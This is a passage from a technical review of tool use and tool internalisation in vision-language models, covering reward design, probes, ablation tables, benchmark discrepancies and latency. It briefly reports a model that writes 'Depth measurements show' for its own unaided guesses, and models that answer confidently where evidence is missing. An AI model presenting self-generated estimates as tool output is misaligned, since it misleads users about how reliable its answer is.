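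The reward adjustment for opening a slot is +0.45 when every rollout fails, zero when two-thirds succeed, and −0.15 when all succeed. It is the same for right and wrong answers, so on hard questions the model gets extra reward for opening a slot even if the slot doesn't help. By the end of training, BEE used slots on about 41% of hard questions and 0.2% of easy ones. Since the reward directly encourages this pattern, the pattern is weak evidence that the model can detect when it needs help.

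Chen and colleagues measure the benefit of slots with Net Tool Gain, the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of questions on which the model used a tool. It rose from 6.2% with ordinary rewards to 66.0% with the difficulty term. Some of this rise is automatic, because the model now opens slots mainly on questions it often fails, where there are few correct answers to break. The comparison also seems to be with the original base model. If so, Net Tool Gain includes the effects of everything else the model learned in training, not just the effect of the slots.

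Training without slots is a better control. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same amount of training in several versions (accuracy in percent):

| Version | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.4 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text reasoning only, no slots | 82.7 | 74.5 | 72.8 |
| Slots filled with meaningless tokens | 79.1 | 73.5 | 68.3 |
| Slots filled with tokens for the original image | 80.6 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
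| BEE | 83.8 | 75.4 | 73.8 |

The text-only version keeps at least 85% of BEE's gain on every test, and the remaining gain is about two questions per benchmark. Filling the slots with unhelpful contents gives worse results than having no slots, so comparing BEE only with those versions would greatly overstate the value of its predicted pictures.

BEE depends on its slots once it has learned to use them. When the researchers replaced all the tokens in the slots with copies of a single token at test time, accuracy on HR-Bench 4K fell from 75.4% to 69.6%. But the text-only model scored 74.5% on the same benchmark without generating any picture tokens.

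## Which tool results a model can learn to produce by itself

BEE's tokens represent images, but many tools return results that are easier to express in text, such as recognised text, the table behind a chart or a distance in metres. A model might learn to produce these results itself, but only if it receives the evidence needed to work them out.

The limit follows from the resizing step. Let $\Phi_B(I)$ be the picture that the encoder receives after the software has shrunk image $I$ to the pixel budget $B$. Take two street photos that differ only in the word on a small shop sign, and suppose that shrinking turns both signs into the same smudge:

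$$\Phi_B(I_1) = \Phi_B(I_2)$$

The model then has identical input for both photos, so it gives any particular answer the same probability for both. Training that makes it right more often about the first sign therefore also makes it wrong more often about the second. Training can't teach it to tell the two photos apart, but a text recogniser that works on the original files can still distinguish them.

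### Rerunning the tool on the shrunken image

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues turn this argument into a test, the encoder-view probe. It applies to repairable questions, which a model gets wrong by itself and right once it has a tool's result. The program shrinks the image exactly as the model's own software would, enlarges it again and runs the same tool on that copy. If the new result still leads the model to the correct answer, the question is computation-bound. Otherwise it is information-bound. In symbols, a question is computation-bound when

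$$\hat{y}\big(T(U(\Phi_B(I)),\, c)\big) = y^*$$

where $T$ is the tool, $c$ its inputs (such as a crop box), $U$ the enlargement, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer given the tool's result, and $y^*$ the correct answer.

Suppose a bar chart measures 1000 by 700 pixels and the question is how much taller one bar is than its neighbour. The model misjudges a bar and gets the difference wrong. When a chart parser returns 42 and 35, the model answers 7. At 700,000 pixels, the chart fits within the 1,280-token budget used earlier for Qwen2.5-VL, so the software barely resizes it. The parser finds the same two values in the copy the encoder receives, so the question is computation-bound.

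A text recogniser can read the sign in the original 4K street photo. Under the same budget as before, the sign is only 21 by 10 pixels in the encoder's copy, and enlarging it only makes the smudges bigger. The recogniser returns nothing useful from this copy, so the model stays wrong and the question is information-bound. Under Qwen's default budget, the sign keeps its full size and the same question becomes computation-bound. The label therefore depends on the tool and the pixel budget as well as the question.

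Cui and colleagues also use the probe to help select training data. When a question is information-bound, they raise the budget to the lowest setting at which the probe succeeds. If no allowed setting works, they discard the question.

### Pixels that arrive but go unread

The probe checks the pixels that enter the encoder, but detail can still be lost after that point. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) found that rankings of which images are most similar diverged by 40 to 60% before and after the connector, the small network that converts the encoder's output for the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that visual information in LLaVA-OneVision builds up over the language model's layers and then drops. A computation-bound label therefore means that a tool could have used the pixels, but the evidence may no longer be in the model's tokens.

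Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, measured how large this difference is. They collected 2,753 failures by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that an ideally placed zoom corrected. They kept the first view of each image the same and varied only the second. As a control, they repeated each operation on a random region of the same size. When the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, enlarging and re-encoding the pixels the model had already received from the target region fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, against 1 to 3% for random regions. Giving the model the target region's existing visual tokens again fixed only 4 to 19%.

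In one of their examples, a human can easily see that an object in the shrunken region is purple, but Qwen2.5-VL names the colour only after the same pixels are enlarged eight times per side. The probe would classify this question as computation-bound because the probe also enlarges the image. A model that answers from one look gets no enlargement, so it can learn to answer correctly only if its coarse tokens preserve the colour in some form. Such evidence sometimes survives in the tokens. In the counting experiment described earlier, a simple classifier extracted the right count from tokens that the language model had misread.

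New pixels were necessary for 23% of the rescued failures on V*, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photos. These shares fell to 12%, 23% and 23% when the first view still had a quarter of the original's pixels. The higher shares are upper limits, because enlarging the old pixels further rescued some of the questions counted as needing new ones.

The probe has no random-region control, so a few of its labels may be accidental. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) describe how predictions can change with resolution merely because patch boundaries fall in different places.

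### What ordinary tool training leaves behind

Cui and colleagues used the probe to study what a model keeps from training with tools. They trained copies of one supervised checkpoint on the same data with GRPO, some with tools and some without, and ran each version four times. The version trained with tools learned faster and reached a higher peak, 0.76 against 0.72, but then declined while the version trained without them kept improving. For the version trained with tools, the gap between accuracy with and without tools available peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and later shrank to 3.6.

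The internalisation rate is intended to measure how much of the tool's work the model has absorbed. It is the share of repairable questions that the model trained with tools answers correctly without using them and the model trained without tools gets wrong. Among computation-bound questions, the rate peaked at about 19% near step 163 and ended at 14%. Among information-bound questions, it stayed at about 2%.

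When the researchers raised the input resolution for the information-bound questions, those questions became almost as learnable as the others. This is the best evidence for the information argument, because only the input changed.

The 19% is a less certain measure of what practice with tools adds. It counts the questions that only the tool-trained model gets right and ignores those that only the other model gets right. Two training runs without any tools would also differ on some questions. If each run got half of all the questions right and their errors were unrelated, the rate would be 25% even with nothing internalised. Runs from the same checkpoint make similar errors, so chance must have a smaller effect than this, but still some. The 2% can't be used to estimate that effect, because two models that nearly always fail have little opportunity to differ. A small true effect of practice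 with tools would fit the results of Ma and colleagues, whose models reached nearly the same tool-free accuracy whether or not they trained with a crop tool.

Cui and colleagues place the boundary between learnable and unlearnable evidence near one encoder patch, which is 14 pixels on a side in Qwen2.5-VL. The shrunken shop sign is one and a half patches wide but only 0.7 high, so it lies at that boundary. Developers can estimate such sizes before calling a model. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) estimate them in visual tokens in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*. In one example, fitting a sheet of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels within 2,500 tokens leaves a target only 0.40 tokens wide.

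The one-patch cutoff is a rule of thumb at best. Ge and colleagues separated the effect of the target's size from the effect of shrinking the image. Each time the shrink factor doubled, the odds that a failure needed new pixels were multiplied by 1.5 to 1.6. On V* and ZoomBench, the target's size in tokens had no effect on those odds, though small targets more often needed enlargement. In the Tool-to-Self data, the smallest evidence may simply come from the images that were shrunk the most.

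What a commercial model can read by itself also depends on the size of the image. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured how tall capitals had to be for a model to read half of a set of random codes printed on plain backgrounds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 12.0 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide, mostly because the service shrinks large images.

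### Tool-to-Self: taking the tool away gradually

*Tool-to-Self* introduces T2S, a method that explicitly trains a model to reproduce what a tool returned, which is never a goal of ordinary tool training. T2S starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses three specialist tools: a text recogniser, a chart parser, and an object detector combined with cropping.

The first stage is supervised training on 10,000 examples. A much larger Qwen model turns each repaired question into a worked solution with reasoning, a tool request, the tool's real output and the answer. T2S includes the tool outputs in the training loss, with a weight of 0.1, so that the model learns to write them itself. Thyme left them out to prevent this.

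Reinforcement learning then runs for 600 steps. At the start, the program executes every tool request. The probability of execution falls in a straight line to zero at step 500, so halfway there the program withholds about half of the results. Whenever it withholds one, the model has to write its own version and continue from that. The real tool still runs out of the model's sight, and the program compares the two outputs. The reward is

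$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{obs}}$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ scores the answer and $R_{\text{obs}}$ is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's outputs and the hidden real ones. Take a rollout with two withheld results that the model reproduces with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. Its $R_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.7, so it earns 1.35 with a correct answer and 0.35 with a wrong one.

The third component is self-distillation, as in Vision-OPD, except that the teacher is the current model with access to the real tool outputs. The program skips cases where this teacher gives a wrong answer.

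Training can collapse when the current model is used as its own teacher. When Cai and colleagues tried this in Imagine-OPD, accuracy fell to zero on all three benchmarks they checked, and Vision-OPD collapsed in much the same way. T2S stayed stable, possibly because it skips bad teachers and gives self-distillation a weight of only 0.05 alongside the reward for correct answers.

### Which parts of the method matter

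The table shows the results when Cui and colleagues removed or replaced parts of T2S. The rate is for computation-bound questions at the end of training. Fidelity is the average similarity between self-produced and real outputs over the last 100 steps. The score is the average over three groups of benchmarks.

| Version | Average score | Internalisation rate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full T2S | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
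| No prediction of tool outputs in the supervised stage | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
| No reward for matching the hidden output | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.618 |
| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.721 |
| Neither of these two signals | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.552 |
| Tool removed suddenly at step 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| Charge for each tool call instead of withholding | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |
| GRPO without tools | 70.8 | – | – |

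Learning to predict tool outputs before reinforcement learning makes the largest difference of any single part. The penalty for each tool call gives the lowest rate, about the same as ordinary tool training. It discourages tool calls but doesn't teach the model to produce the tools' results itself.

The rate excludes questions that the model trained without tools also learned to answer, so even a model that reproduced every tool perfectly would score below 1. A rate of 0.42 therefore doesn't mean that the model absorbed 42% of what the tools can do. The rate also has the one-way bias described above, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.14 to 0.42.

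To check whether T2S taught the model anything new, the researchers gave the trained model and the base model up to 256 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If training had only made existing abilities easier to trigger, the base model should have caught up given enough attempts. The trained model stayed ahead on all three benchmarks tested, and its lead grew on the mathematics benchmark MathVision.

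However, a weakness of this reward is that making a request can only add to it, because a rollout without self-produced outputs has an $R_{\text{obs}}$ of zero. This may be one reason why the model continued to write tool requests after the program had stopped executing them. Because $R_{\text{obs}}$ is an average, a single easy request also gives a higher $R_{\text{obs}}$ than an easy one and a hard one, so some of the rise in fidelity could come from easier requests.

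### SpatialCLI: learning from depth and pose tools

Wei and colleagues predicted that training could replace object detection and depth tools, but they didn't test this. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with harder tools. Its model can request boxes around objects, object outlines, distances in metres, and the direction in which an object faces or the camera moved.

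These tools rarely need pixels that the model lacks. The depth estimator, for example, processes images at a resolution of 504 pixels, lower than a vision-language model usually receives. The tools mostly add computation, which, by the information argument, a model could in principle learn to do itself.

Qwen3-VL-8B first learns to use the tools from about 2,000 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning. A much larger model then rewrites each of about 42,000 successful rollouts as a short chain of reasoning that states the tools' results in words. Qwen3-VL-8B trains on these rewritten versions without tools, and on the original rollouts with tools so that it can still call them.

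The team built a test of 516 multiple-choice questions, SpatialCLI-Bench, that combine several of these skills. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Worked examples and reinforcement learning with tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
| The same, then training on the rewritten rollouts | 72.7 | 91.3 |

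Learning to use the tools raised accuracy by 25 points when the tools were available, but by only five when they weren't. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with crop-and-zoom training, most of the gain remained without the tool. The difference makes sense because a model still has to interpret a crop itself, whereas a model that always receives the number from a depth estimator gets no practice in estimating it.

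Training on the tools' findings, written out as text, accounts for much of the final gain in accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues trained on final answers alone, accuracy without tools was 52.7%. When they included the written findings but not the tool-use rollouts, it was 71.1%.

In one example, the model must work out from two photos which of two objects is farther right, which is closer and how the camera moved. The untrained model wrongly concludes, after much wavering, that a yellow ball is closer than a plastic bottle. With tools, the trained model receives depths of 0.351 metres for the bottle and 0.637 metres for the ball, and answers correctly. Without tools, it generates its own estimates of 0.362 and 0.615 metres and reaches the same answer.

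Results on other tests depend on how closely those tests resemble the training data. On MindCube, which asks about scenes photographed from several viewpoints, accuracy without tools rose from 29.3% to 73.8%, but 10,000 of the 37,000 training tasks came from MindCube's own training set. On two sets of camera questions from the benchmark MMSI, which supplied no training tasks, the gains were 8.1 and 6.5 points. SpatialCLI-Bench may also favour the model, because the team wrote its questions from the outputs of specialist tools. However, two human reviewers answered the questions independently, and the team kept only the questions where their answers matched the generated one.

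The larger model came closer to matching its score with tools when it worked without them. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 76.3% on SpatialCLI-Bench without tools, 3.6 points more than the 8-billion-parameter version, while their scores with tools were almost equal. The larger model also started 11 points higher, so this is only weak evidence that size makes internalisation itself easier.

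### What imperfect copies mean for reliability

The tool outputs that SpatialCLI's model produces by itself are less like the real ones than the example suggests. On 1,000 requests in the tools' own format, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 61 out of 100 for agreement with the real outputs. This score can't be compared directly with T2S's fidelity of 0.783 because the requests and tools differ, and neither number is the percentage of outputs that were correct.

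How much an error matters depends on the question. For depth, Zhou and colleagues use

$$\text{similarity} = \exp(-\text{mean relative error})$$

which gives 0.97 for the bottle and the ball. Now suppose two objects are 2.00 and 2.10 metres away and the model swaps the two distances. The similarity is 0.95, yet the model gets the order wrong. If it doubles both distances instead, the similarity is only 0.37 and the order is right. Text is less forgiving. If a model copies the amount $374,355 as $374,855, six of the seven characters after the dollar sign match, but the answer is wrong by $500.

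A real tool can also catch the model's mistakes. A text recogniser, for example, is trained separately and often works from a sharper image. When the model produces the reading itself, that reading comes from the same network and tokens as the rest of the answer, so the two are likely to be wrong together. Training the model to agree with the tool also teaches it the tool's errors, because $R_{\text{obs}}$ rewards matching the tool's output even when that output is wrong.

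Users may not notice that no tool ran. In its tool-free answer about the bottle and the ball, SpatialCLI's model wrote "Depth measurements show" before giving its own estimates. Someone who reads only the answer would reasonably assume that a tool had produced those estimates.

The risk is greatest when the evidence is missing entirely. Vohra and Xu examined questions that commercial models got wrong when given a whole photo but right when given the same photo in enlarged tiles. The models could choose an option saying that the image lacked enough detail, and both Claude and Gemini models chose it about half the time. But the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48% of these cases, compared with 5 to 9% for the Claude models. A model that has learned to fill in tool results also needs to be able to decline. T2S gives it little practice at this because the data selection aims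 to keep only evidence that the model's input can support, although 30% of the supervised examples contain invalid tool results.

SpatialCLI's model can still call its tools, so a developer can reserve them for questions where a wrong measurement would have serious consequences. Using them adds 18.6 points on SpatialCLI-Bench.

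## Benchmark comparisons between separately trained models

A tool can improve one model without making tool-using models better than tool-free ones in general. Most claims about which kind is better rest on comparing the scores of models trained by different teams. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang et al.) uses such a comparison to argue for internal perception. The table below gives accuracy in percent for models that all derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner crop the image, while MoCA answers in one generation.

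| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 71.4 | 69.2 | 54.3 | 68.2 |
| DeepEyes | 88.9 | 73.1 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.3 | 72.8 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| MoCA | 86.6 | 74.2 | 54.8 | 73.8 |

### Whether tools trade reasoning for perception

Wang and colleagues argue that training with image tools often produces a "seesaw effect", in which a model sees better but reasons worse. Their numbers fit this. DeepEyes gains 17.5 points on V* but loses 9.1 on MMMU and 3.3 on MathVista, and Pixel Reasoner shows the same pattern with smaller losses. VL-Rethinker, a model trained for reasoning, goes the other way, gaining 6.7 points on MathVista and losing 3.2 on V*. MoCA improves on all four tests, though by only half a point on MMMU. It also improves on document tests, most of all on SlideVQA, where it scores 58.3% and its base 38.9%. (The paper's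 text gives 58.3 as the score on DUDE, another document test, but its tables have 45.1 there.)

Zheng and colleagues measured the opposite effect on reasoning for DeepEyes, their own model. They report 70.1% on MathVista, about two points above the base, and gains of 1.0 to 4.3 points on five other reasoning tests. Those tests don't include MMMU, where Wang and colleagues report their largest loss, so that loss could still be real. But the two teams' MathVista scores for the same model differ by 5.2 points, which is more than the loss Wang and colleagues report on that test.

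Where the seesaw does occur, the training data is a more likely cause than the tool. Zheng and colleagues found that training on photo questions alone lowered a maths score and that adding charts and reasoning questions restored it. MoCA's training set is 36% science and maths questions, and another 44% concerns documents, charts and manuals. When Wang and colleagues trained a version on this set with rewards only for final answers, even that version beat the base model on V*, MMMU and MathVista, so ordinary reinforcement learning on mixed data already avoided the seesaw.

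### Running the models in one environment

*Tool-to-Self* compares more models and says all its scores were reproduced in a single evaluation environment. The rows below show the models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. OCRBench tests text reading, and MathVision tests visual maths.

| Model | Tool at test time | ChartQA | OCRBench | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
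| Base | No | 84.5 | 69.7 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 68.5 | 22.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Yes | 76.2 | 77.5 | 84.3 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 26.3 |
| Thyme | Yes | 85.1 | 86.3 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 27.6 |
| Mini-o3 | Yes | 85.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 75.5 | 68.5 | 25.7 |
| DeepEyes | Yes | 69.4 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 73.9 | 69.8 | 26.6 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Yes | 72.2 | 88.2 | 81.8 | 77.9 | 73.8 | 28.9 |
| GRPO without tools | No | 85.3 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 23.7 |
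| ZwZ-7B | No | 71.4 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 25.0 |
| T2S | No | 86.9 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 28.9 |

The best tool-using model leads the best tool-free one by 7.0 points on OCRBench and 2.4 on HR-Bench 4K. The best tool-free model leads by 1.4 points on ChartQA, 2.9 on DocVQA (89.8 against 86.9%) and 2.8 on GQA, a test of general questions about photos (58.0 against 55.2%). On V*, HR-Bench 8K and MathVision, the best models of the two kinds are within 0.2 points of each other. The paper lists V* among the tests where tools keep an advantage. Tools do have an advantage over T2S on that test, but hardly any over ZwZ-7B, another tool-free model, which trails the tool-using Mini-o3 by the equivalent of less than one question.

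These comparisons show little sign of the seesaw. All five tool-using models scored higher than their base models on MathVision. Three of them scored much lower on ChartQA, but so did ZwZ-7B, which has no tool.

A shared environment doesn't guarantee that every model ran properly. DeepEyes scores 46.0% on MMBench, a general test on which its base scores 86.5%. A 40-point drop on one test looks more like a problem with the scorer reading the answer format than a loss of ability. Vision-OPD-4B scores 74.1% on V*, about 18 points below the 92.2% that Zhao and colleagues list for it. DeepEyesV2's scores on V* and both HR-Bench versions match earlier published ones to the decimal, so some values may have been copied instead of rerun. T2S leads plain GRPO by 11.9 points on V*, but GRPO had ended up 5.2 points below the base, so T2S gains only 6.7 points over the base.

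### One look against the official zoom tool

In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei and colleagues compared ZwZ-8B with its base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which used its developers' zoom tool. The table also includes their tool-free versions of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the DeepEyes and Thyme questions, which come from a separate comparison on the same tests.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld (English) | Average |
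|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 66.0 | 76.5 |
| Official zoom tool | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 79.1 |
| Trained on DeepEyes questions, no tool | 88.5 | 84.8 | 80.1 | 68.7 | 80.5 |
| Trained on Thyme questions, no tool | 91.6 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 71.1 | 80.9 |
| ZwZ-8B, no tool | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 81.9 |

ZwZ-8B beats the tool-using version by 2.8 points on average. Wei and colleagues take this as direct evidence that their method transfers the benefit of the zoom tool to the model's weights. But only ZwZ-8B was trained on extra questions, 74,000 of them. Ordinary tool-free training on the DeepEyes or Thyme questions was also enough to beat the tool-using version, so extra training explains most of the lead.

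The missing comparison is with a model trained on the same questions with the tool available. Ma and colleagues ran that comparison using their own questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored about six points higher with the tool than a copy trained and tested without one. For models built on the older 7B base, Wei and colleagues report nearly equal averages of 75.9% for ZwZ-7B and 76.1% for Mini-o3.

### One model, many scores

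Many tables include DeepEyes, so its V* score can be used to check them all. *DeepEyesV2* (2025), the paper on its successor, rescored DeepEyes with a public toolkit and warned that the results might differ slightly from the original ones. Zhao and colleagues ran the released DeepEyes model three times with its official settings.

| Source of the score | DeepEyes on V* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V* | Gain |
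|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues (its developers) | 90.1 | 71.2 | 18.9 |
| Wang and colleagues (MoCA) | 88.9 | 71.4 | 17.5 |
| Wei and colleagues, same score as in *DeepEyesV2* | 85.6 | 78.5 | 7.1 |
| *Tool-to-Self* | 84.3 | 78.5 | 5.8 |
| Wang and colleagues (*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*) | 83.3 | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 81.8 | – | – |

The highest and lowest DeepEyes scores are 8.3 points apart, or about 16 questions. The gain over the base model varies even more, from 5.8 to 18.9 points, because the papers with the highest DeepEyes scores also have the lowest base scores. Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole training run with the released code and got 85.5%, which is also below the original 90.1%.

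Scoring rules may explain part of this. None of the three V* scores that Wang and colleagues report for MoCA, DeepEyes and the base model corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 191. For example, 170 correct answers would be 89.0%, not 88.9%. They may have averaged several runs or used the marking procedure from their training, which gives partial credit, such as 0.9 for the right option letter outside the required answer box.

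Imagine-OPD-4B has the same problem as DeepEyes. Its developers reported 83.3% on HR-Bench 4K, but Zhao and colleagues got 75.3% with the released settings, and *Tool-to-Self* reports 74.6%, slightly below its figure for the untrained base. The two separate reruns agree with each other, which is a good reason to doubt the published score. Zhao and colleagues still list 83.3% in their comparison table, where it is the highest HR-Bench 4K score among models with the same base.

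### How much 191 questions can settle

Even a perfectly run test has sampling error, because another set of questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On the 191 questions of V*, the standard error is 2.3 points for DeepEyes at 88.9% and 2.5 points for MoCA at 86.6%. The 95% interval for DeepEyes is about 84% to 93%. On the 200 questions of HR-Bench 4K, the standard error at 75% accuracy is 3.1 points, so the 1.4-point spread among the three trained models in the MoCA table is very weak evidence that they differ in accuracy.

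These intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better, because both models answered the same questions. The lead depends only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. If there are $a$ questions that only DeepEyes gets right and $b$ that only MoCA gets right, DeepEyes leads by $(a-b)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{a+b}/n$. For example, if $a$ is 12 and $b$ is 8, DeepEyes leads by 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Readers can't work out $a$ and $b$ from the averages in a published table.

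Papers report different scores for DeepEyes because each team ran and scored the model differently. Sampling error can't explain the differences, since every paper uses the same 191 questions. The spread in scores is larger than most of the leads in these tables.

### What differs besides the tool

Separately trained systems differ in at least five other ways:

- **Training data.** Nearly half of DeepEyes's questions come from the V* benchmark's own training set, according to *Thinking with Images via Self-Calling Agent* (2025), which reused them. Only a fifth of MoCA's questions are about high-resolution scenes.
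- **Base model.** Newer systems often start from Qwen3-VL or Qwen3.5 and appear in tables beside older ones built on Qwen2.5-VL. Variants of one base differ too. Qwen3-VL-4B scores 72.9% on HR-Bench 8K in its Instruct version and 66.9% in its Thinking version.
- **Resolution.** Zhao and colleagues evaluated their DeepEyes replica with up to 16,384 visual tokens for the whole image and their own model, FaithTwI, with up to 10,240. Under the lower limit, an 8K image keeps about 49% of its width instead of 62%.
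- **Prompts.** With the DeepEyes prompt and no tool, Zhao and colleagues measured 71.9% on V* for the 7B base. Shao and colleagues got 80.6% when they had it answer directly. The wording of the prompt may therefore account for much of the disagreement about the base.
- **Reward.** DeepEyes earned a bonus for cropping and MoCA for useful descriptions, while ZwZ earned a reward only for correct answers.

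### The same data with and without the tool

Some teams remove most of these differences by training their own tool-free version. For FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues started both versions from the same supervised checkpoint and trained them on the same pool of questions. The tool-using version scored higher on all six tests, by 3.2 points on V* (90.1% against 86.9%), 3.4 on HR-Bench 4K, 6.7 on HR-Bench 8K and 5.8 on ZoomBench, but only 1.0 on the English MME-RealWorld and 1.7 on the Chinese version.

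FaithTwI's largest lead is on the 8K images, which are reduced to half their width before the model receives them. The text-only version of DeepEyes also fell furthest behind on HR-Bench 8K. On V*, crops rarely add new pixels, yet FaithTwI leads by about six questions. However, the shared checkpoint had already been trained to zoom, which may favour the version that kept zooming.

This comparison is better evidence for the tool than any ranking of separately developed models. It is also less favourable to tool-free training than Ma and colleagues' result for the same 7B base, where the tool added about one point. FaithTwI's developers chose training questions on which a crop helped, so their training did far more to encourage cropping.

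Scores are closer among models trained from newer bases. Zhao and colleagues also trained FaithTwI from Qwen3.5-4B and compared it with six other models built on that base. FaithTwI leads on V* (95.1%, against 92.2% for the best tool-free models) and HR-Bench 8K (84.5% against 83.4%). Tool-free models lead on HR-Bench 4K (87.8% against 86.2%) and the English MME-RealWorld (77.0% against 73.7%). The other models' scores come from their own papers, which makes the comparison less reliable.

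### P2R: separate roles for perceiving and reasoning

Some designs fall between the external loop and internal perception. *Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles, in a fixed order. As the Perceiver, the model receives the photo and the question and writes the coordinates of boxes around the relevant objects. A program draws the boxes on the photo and cuts out the crops. As the Reasoner, the same model receives the marked photo, the crops and the question, and answers. Like an external loop, the method uses cropping software and encodes new images, but the model never decides whether to crop and can't replace a badly placed box.

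Training improves one role at a time. In the Perceiver's phase, the model proposes eight sets of boxes for each question. The Reasoner stays fixed and answers from each set, and the set gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the Reasoner's phase, the Perceiver stays fixed and the model is trained to answer from the Perceiver's boxes. This method needs no annotated boxes, but a bad box can still get a reward because the Reasoner also has the whole photo and may find the answer there.

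Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 10,000 questions taken from the DeepEyes, VisualProbe and ZwZ sets (accuracy in percent):

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one look | 81.7 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| Untrained, two roles | 89.0 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Trained, two roles | 93.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 |

The two-step procedure accounts for 6.2 of the 11.0 points of average gain before any training. It also added 8.4 points to the trained model's score on V*, which was 84.8% when the model answered in one look. With correct boxes from the benchmark's annotations, the untrained model scored 90.6%, answering only three more questions correctly than with its own boxes. This means it could already find most of the targets when asked to locate them before answering.

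The gains are larger when a question concerns a single object. On HR-Bench 8K, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 92.0% on such questions and from 60.3% to 69.0% on questions about several objects.

ZwZ-4B, which has the same base model as P2R but uses no crops, scores nearly the same: 92.7% on V*, 81.8% on HR-Bench 4K and 79.5% on HR-Bench 8K. However, P2R's reported gain on HR-Bench 8K is about twice as large (13.5 points against 6.6), mainly because Li and colleagues measured 67.0% for the untrained model and Wei and colleagues measured 72.9%. On ZoomBench, Zhao and colleagues report 55.7% for ZwZ-4B and 52.5% for P2R.

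Li and colleagues also compared P2R's training with text-only GRPO on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where the untrained model scored 47.7%. After one iteration, P2R scored 54.8% and text-only GRPO scored 53.8%, so training without crops improved the score by 6.1 points, compared with 7.1 for P2R. After three iterations, P2R scored 57.1% and text-only GRPO scored 55.1%. With 1,919 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

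## Measured costs, and learning when to call a tool

When two models score within a point or two of each other, the choice between them can depend on how much computation and memory each uses. With an external loop, each crop requires the model to write extra text and the encoder to process another image, and the longer context takes up more memory.

Cropping takes almost no time, but specialist tools require more computation. The three in *Tool-to-Self* are separate neural networks: GOT-OCR 2.0 for text, DePlot for charts and Grounding DINO for locating objects. A developer who wants them at run time has to host them alongside the main model and handle their failures.

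Multi-turn training is also harder, because rollouts have to wait for their tools and faulty demonstrations are easy to miss. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found public training examples in which broken code still returned a correct result, so they had to rerun all the code in a sandbox and discard the examples that failed.

### Adding up the delay

For a rollout with $n$ tool calls, the total delay is roughly

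$$T = \sum_{k=0}^{n}\big(a\,v_k + b\,g_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the number of new input tokens at turn $k$ (the photo at turn 0, then one crop per turn), $g_k$ is the number of tokens the model writes, and $x_k$ is the time the tool takes. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the seconds per input token and per written token. A model processes input tokens in parallel but writes output tokens one at a time, so $b$ is much larger than $a$.

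The following numbers are illustrative. A photo takes 4,000 tokens and each crop takes 500. The model processes each input token in 0.1 milliseconds and writes each output token in 20 milliseconds. It writes 100 tokens for the final answer and another 80 for each tool call. The cropping software takes 0.1 seconds per call.

| Crops | Writing (s) | Processing images (s) | Running the tool (s) | Total (s) | Total without caching (s) |
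|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.15 | 4.56 |
| 4 | 8.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 9.40 | 11.38 |

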